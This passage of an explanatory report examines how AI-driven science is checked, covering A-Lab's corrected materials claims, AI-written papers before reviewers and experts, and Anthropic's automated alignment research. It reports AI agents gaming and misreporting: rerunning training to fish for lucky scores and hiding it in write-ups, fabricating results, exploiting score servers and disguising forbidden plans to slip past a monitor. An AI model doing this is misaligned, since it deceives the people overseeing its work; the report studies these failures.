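Gerbrand Ceder, one of the two leaders of the A-Lab project, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he had no doubt that a human could do a higher-quality refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the fits looked like a beginner's work, but not to the complaint that they identified the wrong crystals, since identifying them correctly is part of what the laboratory was supposed to achieve.

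Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. They report that re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

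| | Original paper, November 2023 | Corrected paper, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not made by A-Lab | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The corrected numbers add up, but the old ones still appear. The copy of the paper in the public archive PubMed Central has the new title and abstract, followed by the old one-sentence summary, which reports "41 novel compounds" from 58 targets. Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* gives the laboratory a misidentification rate of 12%, which seems to be five out of 41. But the team removed one of those five because it was in the training data, not because it was misidentified. The other four are 10% of the remaining 40, and it is undecided whether they were misidentified.

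Most of the gap between the critics' count of zero and the team's count of 36 comes from what each side counted. The team counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard Mg₃NiO₄ is a success, and the corrected paper still lists it as one of the two extra compounds. The critics asked whether A-Lab had made anything that chemists did not already know. (Their table also covers 36 compounds, but this is a coincidence, since it includes the two that people finished by hand.)

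Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty in their correction. Its supplement has a table of earlier literature for every target. Of the 42 compounds still listed as reported successes (the 40 plus the two finished by hand), 38 have an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition. Szymanski and colleagues found no earlier report for the other four. The critics had already rejected two of these, one because the fit was very poor and the other because there was no evidence of the predicted order.

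Some disagreement about the facts remains. The team maintains that no satisfactory fit is possible without the target in any of its 36 cases. The critics had proposed that several of the same powders were mixtures of known compounds. They worked from poorer data than the team, which had the original measurements, but the team was judging its own work.

### What the old measurements could settle

Both re-analyses used the patterns that A-Lab had recorded in its 17 days, so they were closer to a reproduction than a replication, but they still settled a lot. The missing peak at 21.1° could have been noticed on the day of publication. For another compound, Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the ordered model predicts a peak at 18.4° that is 59% as high as the tallest one, while the disordered model predicts 33%. A-Lab's model greatly overestimated this peak. Checking whether a compound was already known required only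 a more thorough search of the literature.

The existing X-ray data could not settle other questions. One target was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the predicted ordered crystal gives nearly the same pattern as a disordered one known since the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues could fit A-Lab's pattern with the known disordered compound plus a little tin oxide, which makes that compound the more likely explanation. But neither they nor the Berkeley team could rule out order in the powder by refitting the same pattern.

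The four inconclusive compounds have a similar problem, because their X-ray patterns are too close to those of known crystals. A-Lab has four furnaces and could have remade all four compounds at once, but another eight-minute X-ray scan would probably have been just as ambiguous. The compounds needed a different kind of measurement. An electron microscope with an X-ray detector (SEM-EDS) can identify the elements in a single grain. It can therefore distinguish one compound of four elements from a mixture of two simpler compounds, but not an ordered crystal from a disordered one with the same composition. That would take a method sensitive to the positions of the atoms, such as neutron diffraction, which works for some pairs of elements.

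Another group has independently made at least one of the compounds, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇. A-Lab had reported a structure that repeats every 12 layers, but the group found one that repeats every six. This is evidence against A-Lab's identification, although the two powders were made from different recipes and could in principle differ.

In a broader test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 other compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and heated many of the samples for another week. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 (9%) met that standard. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structures.

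That rate is not directly comparable with A-Lab's, because most of the 34 were metallic compounds and A-Lab made oxides and phosphates. Success rates in earlier tests with other selections ranged from 0 out of 15 to 15 out of 16, with the best result in a chemical family that chemists already understood well. Like A-Lab, the Florida group made some compounds that turned out not to be new. It had screened out known compounds mainly with the databases, and a later literature search showed that three of its products had already been reported. One of these was in the catalogue of measured crystals even though the Materials Project had marked it as theoretical, the label that A-Lab had used to choose its targets.

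### What the laboratory changed

In October 2025, three months before the correction, A-Lab's group published a replacement for the software that analyzes the patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of known crystals and refines the promising ones. If several explanations fit about equally well, the program lists them all. The team can add the computed target to the candidates, and if a known compound fits equally well, the program flags this and suggests a further measurement such as SEM-EDS. People can then decide between the explanations.

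For one powder made from six elements, the program found four explanations, with residuals between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main crystals, but they differed on the third. The old refinement program rewarded low residuals, so it would have tended to favor the 2.20% explanation, although so small a difference is almost no evidence of which explanation is right.

Fei and colleagues tested the program on 20 mixtures of purchased powders, whose contents they knew because they had mixed them. It identified all 20 from eight-minute scans, while a widely used commercial program identified 18. On 20 powders from real reactions in A-Lab, it accounted for every peak in 15 cases, compared with 16 for a human expert and seven for the commercial program. This second test is weaker evidence because the expert had seen the new program's suggestions, so the two readings were not independent,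 and because a wrong crystal can also account for every peak.

The new program does not determine which elements share positions in a crystal, and the group says this still needs an expert. It should make the most common error identified in the critique less likely, because the known disordered compound will often appear on the list alongside the predicted one. But if that compound is missing from the reference database, as many are, the program can't suggest it.

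The laboratory has been slower to adopt a second kind of measurement. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a study that used A-Lab, the researchers still checked the products mainly by X-ray diffraction and used the electron microscope on the ingredients. In *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026), a study of ion-conducting ceramics in a self-driving laboratory, an automated microscope measured the elements at 200 points in each sample, and the researchers combined these readings with the X-ray pattern to work out the composition. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends this kind of independent measurement for future campaigns, along with separate counts of what a laboratory attempted, what it reported and what someone confirmed.

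### Two years at 21 experiments a day

The correction came between 770 and 790 days after publication. At 21 experiments a day, A-Lab could have run about 16,000 more in that time. Chemistry caused little of the delay. The critics took 99 days for their re-analysis, and neither they nor the team needed new samples. The dispute, the second analysis and its review took the other 22 months.

The figure of 16,000 assumes that A-Lab kept up the pace of its 17-day run. Over its first year and a half, it processed 2,455 samples, or about 4.5 a day. At that rate, it would have run around 3,500 experiments before the correction. Most of them would not have built on the 41 compounds, but they would have shared the software used to read the patterns, at least until the new program replaced it.

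Much of that exposure can be reversed, because the laboratory can reanalyze its stored patterns. The new program takes a median of 89 seconds per pattern, so 16,000 patterns would take about 16 days on one workstation, and somewhat longer in practice because a few complicated patterns take hours.

Re-reading the diffraction patterns can't recover experiments that A-Lab never did. The loop keeps a list of reactions between ingredients, which had 88 entries by the end of the 17 days. It skips recipes whose outcomes it can infer from the list, which can eliminate up to 80% of the possible experiments for a target. Szymanski and colleagues consider the software generally reliable at identifying the main crystal in a powder, but less reliable for mixtures. If it misidentifies an intermediate product and adds a false reaction to the list, A-Lab may skip a recipe that would have worked, leaving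 no pattern for anyone to check.

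## AI-written papers before blind reviewers and before experts

Machine learning is a convenient field for testing review because its experiments run on computers. An agent can finish hundreds of them in a few days, with no chemical reactions or cell growth to wait for, so nearly all of the verification delay is the time people need to judge the work. Two groups have had agents produce whole papers for people to judge. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its university partners sent papers to blind reviewers, who did not know which submissions came from AI. A team led from Princeton University gave agents questions that human scientists had just spent months answering, and asked those scientists to grade the results.

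### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana's AI Scientist. A person supplies a broad theme. A language model then proposes ideas, each with a plan for testing it, and drops any that look too much like published work.

The system organizes its experiments as a tree. It writes a program and runs it. If the program crashes, the system marks it as faulty and may try to repair it later. If the program works, another model checks the graphs for problems such as missing labels. The system then writes several variations at once, mostly on the programs that a language model rates highest. It repeats this process in four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts to see which ones mattered. Each stage starts from the best program of the previous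 one, so an unnoticed error in an early program can affect everything after it. Finally, the system writes the paper and reviews it.

The built-in reviewer combines five AI reviews into one decision. Lu and colleagues tested it on real conference submissions from 2025 and found a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as for human reviewers in the second NeurIPS trial. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of conference-accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejects.) But the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, who turned down far more of the accepted papers. Approval by the AI reviewer therefore multiplies the odds that the conference accepted a paper by about 1.6, compared with about 2.8 for approval by the human reviewers.

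### One paper passes

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, welcomes negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging came from AI, but not which. One of the three scored 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, which put it in the top 45%, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper because it had decided beforehand to withdraw every AI-written paper, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had rules for such work.

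The paper tested a way of training neural networks to recombine familiar parts, using arithmetic expressions. The method added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal state from one step of the input to the next. The penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The reviewers liked the frank report of a negative result and considered the work technically sound, but they wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have helped.

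*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), written by the system's makers, reports more problems with the AI-written paper. It does not make clear which part of the network the penalty applies to, some captions are inaccurate, and the datasets may overlap. The possible overlap is the most serious problem, because the comparison needs a held-out test, on data that nobody used or tuned anything to beforehand. If some test expressions also appeared in training, the network could answer them from memory with or without the penalty, and the test could miss a real benefit, so even the negative result is in some doubt.

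The makers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference 32%.

### Uncounted attempts

Lu and colleagues reported all three submissions and sent papers to no other venue. But they had filtered the system's output by hand at every stage, keeping the most promising ideas, experiments and papers. They point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects that people wrote the papers, but it doesn't show how many bad papers come with each good one, which a laboratory needs to know before relying on the system. The team also did part of the reviewers' job while filtering, by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. A blind reviewer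 with a few hours to spare may never check this.

Other developers could disclose much less. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rejections. Suppose a workshop would accept 60% of the papers from a good system and 10% of those from a poor one. If each system submits one paper, the good system is six times as likely to get an acceptance. If each submits 20, the good system is practically certain to get at least one acceptance, but the poor one still has an 88% chance. An announcement that a system "has passed peer review" is then almost no evidence that the system is good.

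Full disclosure solves only part of the problem, because three papers are a small sample. With one acceptance in three, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run acceptance rate runs from 1% to 91%.

### Papers graded by people who had worked on the question

Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could neither look up the answers nor have learned them in training. One question, from the "Personas" paper, was whether people can measure, control and combine a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the other, from the "TabPFN" paper, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The alarm had to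 go off when new data made a model less accurate, but not when the data changed without reducing accuracy.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for running experiments, internet access, and six days, including a one-day extension. People fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research. The scientists behind the original papers then graded the results on a NeurIPS review form.

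| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The graders were impressed by the agents' literature searches and found their first hypotheses similar to the graders' own early ideas.

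The problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificially altered data, with more than 100 hours left. It concluded that signals from inside the model could not provide a better alarm and wrote a paper about that, rather than designing a stronger test or starting again. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed signals don't show that every signal will fail. The paper recommended a simpler alarm, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. That alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

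The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It picked five traits, including cheerfulness and verbosity, and trained the model on text typical of each. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded this paper, objected that the measure might be circular, because training on cheerful text will produce cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed.

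Kirgis and colleagues sort the agents' mistakes into five failure modes. The TabPFN run shows three of them: poor judgement about what counts as publishable evidence, uncreative responses to a flawed design, and an inability to abandon a failing approach. The fourth is poor awareness of resources. The agents could check their spending at any time, yet they used only about $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The fifth is instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early on and later ignores it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

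The framework that connected the model to its tools might have caused some of these problems. It crashed and restarted 14 times during the TabPFN run and five times during the other. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from *Nature*, reports an outside expert's view that a stricter framework would have solved some of the problems. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own framework. This agent did find a real dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The repeat makes a faulty framework a less likely explanation, though it was a single run and the team put less effort into adapting the second framework.

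Much of this evidence came from the agents' logs, which the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing. This process audit showed when each agent gave up an idea and how much time it had left, which readers couldn't learn from the finished paper. The team also found five cases in which a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five.

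### Criticism answered with caveats

Each agent could get criticism of its draft from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the experts. The subagent in the Personas run complained of "hand-picked" traits, the term Africa also used. The one in the TabPFN run pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed signals did not show that no signal could help.

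The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws next to minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Each caveat made the paper a little more accurate, but none fixed the experiment. Africa found the final text so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Both agents also gave too much weight to the one lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another study of agent-written papers, concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

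An overseer could make better use of the same reviews by deciding which objections are fatal and stopping the project early. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision on a paper whose basic argument was unsound, and a person who read the first review might have stopped the project then. But these two cases can't establish how accurate the AI reviewers are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

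A larger experiment suggests that AI reviewers can also be far too generous when they see only the text. Over 12 weeks in 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on the research platform alphaXiv. Two AI judges compared 202 of these with similar human papers, without knowing which were which. They gave the agents an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the humans 7.00, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). But Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that, in the same study, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code when evaluation relied on the text alone. One laboratory set up a journal whose AI reviewers also ran the code, and they found flaws that text-only reviews had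 missed, so the high marks for rigour may mostly reflect careful writing.

### Write-ups that overstate the results

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The research group Epoch AI did find this in a different test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked two agents to invent a technique for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither agent had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

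GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training, and at equal running times the figure was 15%. The gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, achieved no real improvement.

Both agents reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs will on average make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Testing 40 additives and writing up only the best one inflates results in the same way. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model)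 but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also described supposedly new mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or already existed.

Epoch could expose this because it had the transcripts and a human result to compare with, which a reviewer with only the write-up would not have had. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes part of the reason for using the agent.

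GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model in the repeat of the TabPFN task, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The assignment may explain the difference. Epoch's agents had to raise a score, which they could do through reruns. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy a reviewer, which they could try to do with an honest negative result. This is only a guess from a handful of runs, and Sol has a poor record elsewhere. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results" in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

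A test at Carnegie Mellon University suggests that the problem is widespread and persists in newer models. According to a report by Inc. Russia, researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems from specialists at US national laboratories. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a scientific integrity check, usually because they described work that the system had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, but it was also one of the systems tested and had the most papers pass, 11 of 15. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the exact count is uncertain.

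### How far to trust the expert graders

The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa wrote in a side remark in the review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". This is a sign of bias, since an agent could miss the point of Africa's paper and still answer the question well. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and its core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

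But the main objections don't depend on any of this. Anyone can check whether five traits were hand-picked or whether six failures justify a general conclusion, and AI reviewers with no competing paper raised the same points. The experts may have scored the papers a point too low, but a neutral grader would very likely have rejected both too.

The small sample is a bigger limitation. Two rejections out of two are compatible with a long-run acceptance rate of up to 84%, so the count alone hardly conflicts with Sakana's one success in three. The tasks also differed, since Sakana's system could choose its own question within a theme, for a workshop that welcomed failures, while the later agents had to answer an assigned question to the standard of a main conference. The experts explained why each paper failed, and the same reasons appeared in both papers and in the repeat run.

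Agents have also improved since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October 2026, up from 23% in March. These tasks are much shorter than a research project, so success on them is weak evidence about whether an agent can now tell when to abandon a project.

Kirgis and colleagues explain that they studied only two papers because experts on the exact question need days to review each one. If a review takes two days, the 936 studies from alphaXiv would need 1,872 days of expert time, or about eight and a half years of work for one person. A process audit takes additional time. The hundred hours spent on the logs amount to two and a half working weeks, for a handful of runs that lasted six days at most.

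The experts had also done most of the work before the agents started. Nguyen had experience with the TabPFN agent's signals, so he could confirm that they don't work, just as Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis about superbugs. If nobody has answered a question, an expert can still reject a bad argument within days, but confirming a good one would take new experiments. People can therefore use shadow evaluations to estimate how reliable an agent is on questions with known answers, and have to assume that it does about as well on the others.

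Even the known answers are useful only while they are secret. Newer models appeared while Epoch was finishing its study, and their training data probably included the human paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding the human method, which it did not mention in its write-up. The Personas paper has been public since July 2026, so its question is no longer a fair test for any model trained on later data.

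## AI agents doing alignment research at Anthropic, and whether such work can be checked

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which agents running on its Claude models did some of this research. The agents trained other models and usually had a score within hours, so the feedback looks nearly as fast as in mathematics. But the score is a proxy for what people ultimately want to know, which is whether much more capable models will behave well once others depend on them. People can find that out for certain only after such a model is in use.

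### Nine agents and one score

People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour without noticing. Researchers study a scaled-down version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They hope the stronger model will learn the pattern behind the labels instead of copying the mistakes.

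In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do this. The weak model had half a billion weights, or parameters, and the strong one had four billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The team measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

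*PGR = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline)*

The weak baseline is the weak model's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 65% recovers 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. If the strong model ended up at 57%, below the weak baseline, the PGR would be −0.15.

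Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. With the invented accuracies above, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Each agent worked in its own isolated computer environment and shared findings and code with the others. The team gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the people. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they first tested an idea with a small experiment and did a full training run only if the idea passed.

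The comparison with people is uneven because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Two researchers with 800 hours might have done much better than 0.23. The experiment shows that a large amount of automated searching beat a small amount of expert tuning on a problem with an automatic score.

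### From chat replies to a production model

The team withheld the correct labels from the agents. An agent could send its predictions to a server as often as it liked and get back a PGR each time. The agents could therefore tune their methods to the test data without seeing the labels, so the 0.97 is not strictly a held-out test result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

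The team also ran a stricter test by applying two of the agents' methods to new data. One task was to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were right, and the other was to judge computer code. The team could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code for the best method. Even the lower figure was twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the strong model worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code.

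So the best method had captured more than the quirks of one set of chat replies. But the two models were unchanged, and every task was still a choice between two answers.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic was selling, using the company's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be right, combines this estimate with the strong model's own preference by Bayes' rule, and trains on the corrected labels. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the range of chance. On Anthropic's data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences too crudely, because they asked for only a one-letter answer without letting the model reason first.

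According to the technical report, the method that failed to transfer had a PGR of 0.78, and another method had 0.93. The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, and Anthropic's summary both describe the trial as a test of the agents' best method, but nobody has reported whether the 0.97 method would work on a production model. The trial does confirm that a high PGR on two small models doesn't guarantee a gain elsewhere.

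### Attempts to game the score

Several agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some noticed patterns in the data that gave away the answers, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. Others worked out a few hidden answers from changes in their score, or tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the question of how to learn from a weak supervisor, though it would be sensible in ordinary programming.

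Wen and colleagues designed the tasks to resist such tricks, but none of them predicted the ones the agents used. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

The team held out harder or otherwise different questions to test whether a method worked beyond its training data. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still passed, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. A held-out test can therefore share the flaw that made the original score misleading, even when all its questions are new.

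People could still catch such methods by reading them. Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They don't expect this to last if agents go on optimising only for results, and they warn of an "alien science" whose methods work for reasons people can't follow.

### Ten failures and several benchmarks

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of training known faults out of small open models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about 30 minutes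 of training on one graphics processor.

The design closed several gaps in the April experiment. An agent now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and it never saw the test questions. Before training, it had to write a short paper describing the method without any results, and a monitor, also running on Claude, compared the description with the code. The agent could not change the description once it knew the score.

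Agents also had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once. Each benchmark is scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closes. If a model scores 0.6 out of 1 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean, which multiplies these shares together and takes a root. A method that closes 25% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore gets zero, so an agent can't score well by exploiting one easy test.

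For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, but this is a modest standard. The best method for sycophancy closed only 26% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were working on.

A held-out benchmark adds more when it differs more from the tasks the agents worked on. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the agents worked on text puzzles, and the held-out test involved a model using tools. A method that passes both has probably changed something general. For power seeking, the held-out test was another set of games from a collection the agents had already worked on. If that collection measures power seeking badly, both tests will be wrong in the same way.

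Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when agents work on only one benchmark. A team of agents that worked on a single prompt-injection test closed 70.9% of the gap on it, and anyone who saw only that result would have thought the problem mostly solved. On the other two prompt-injection tests in the set, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, meaning it widened the gap on one of them. Three other teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, with similar results.

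### What the further tests leave to a proxy

The methods didn't depend on one particular model. They still worked when the training was repeated on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This matters because people would want to use such methods on the next, more capable generation. But the original models had at most seven billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion. That is small compared with leading models, so this test can't reveal failures that appear only in very capable models.

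Petri, an automated audit, comes closer to ordinary use. One AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and a judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). The methods made the models safer for almost every fault and length of conversation. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, so selection didn't inflate this result. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the agents and monitors also ran on Claude. If Claude models all fail to recognise some kind of deception, the agent could leave it in place and the judge would not penalise it.

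The audit also gives some indication of how far up the leaderboard the benchmark score remains a good guide. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The winner had a higher benchmark score than the middle method but showed no measurable gain over it in the audit. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two faults, so it is unclear whether the benefit really levels off.

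A model can become safer by becoming less useful. The study therefore disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions. But the samples were small, so the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten faults, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, just under what the check could detect. The check can rule out a collapse in these three abilities, but it did not test any others.

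Refusing requests is another easy way to make a model look safe. In a separate run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour together, and the team rejected any version that refused more harmless requests than before. The best accepted version scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed this check. Without it, the agents would have delivered a model that looked more than twice as improved but refused more harmless requests. The team could screen out over-refusal because it had anticipated the problem and could measure it, but a side effect that nobody had anticipated would have gone into the winning version.

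The study also used a model closer to production than the April experiment did. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's Petri alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Unlike in April, the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent test.

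After the runs, Claude models audited the agents' records for cheating, which no person would have had time to do. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a lucky score, as agents had in Epoch's test. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% is a lower limit because it excludes any cheating the Claude models missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

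### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

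This evidence is weaker than it sounds, and Chen and colleagues don't call it a direct comparison. The people couldn't improve their ideas because they never saw any results, while the agents had scores for about 150 methods per fault. The highest of 150 scores is also partly luck, as is the best of many reruns. A held-out test removes most of the advantage from luck, because a method that was lucky on one test usually won't be lucky on the next.

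The study has firmer evidence that agents can do about as well without human ideas. Their results were similar in 30 runs that started from one of the human proposals and another 30 in which they chose their own direction. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. People mattered more in choosing what to measure. They picked the faults, inspected the benchmarks and decided what would disqualify a method.

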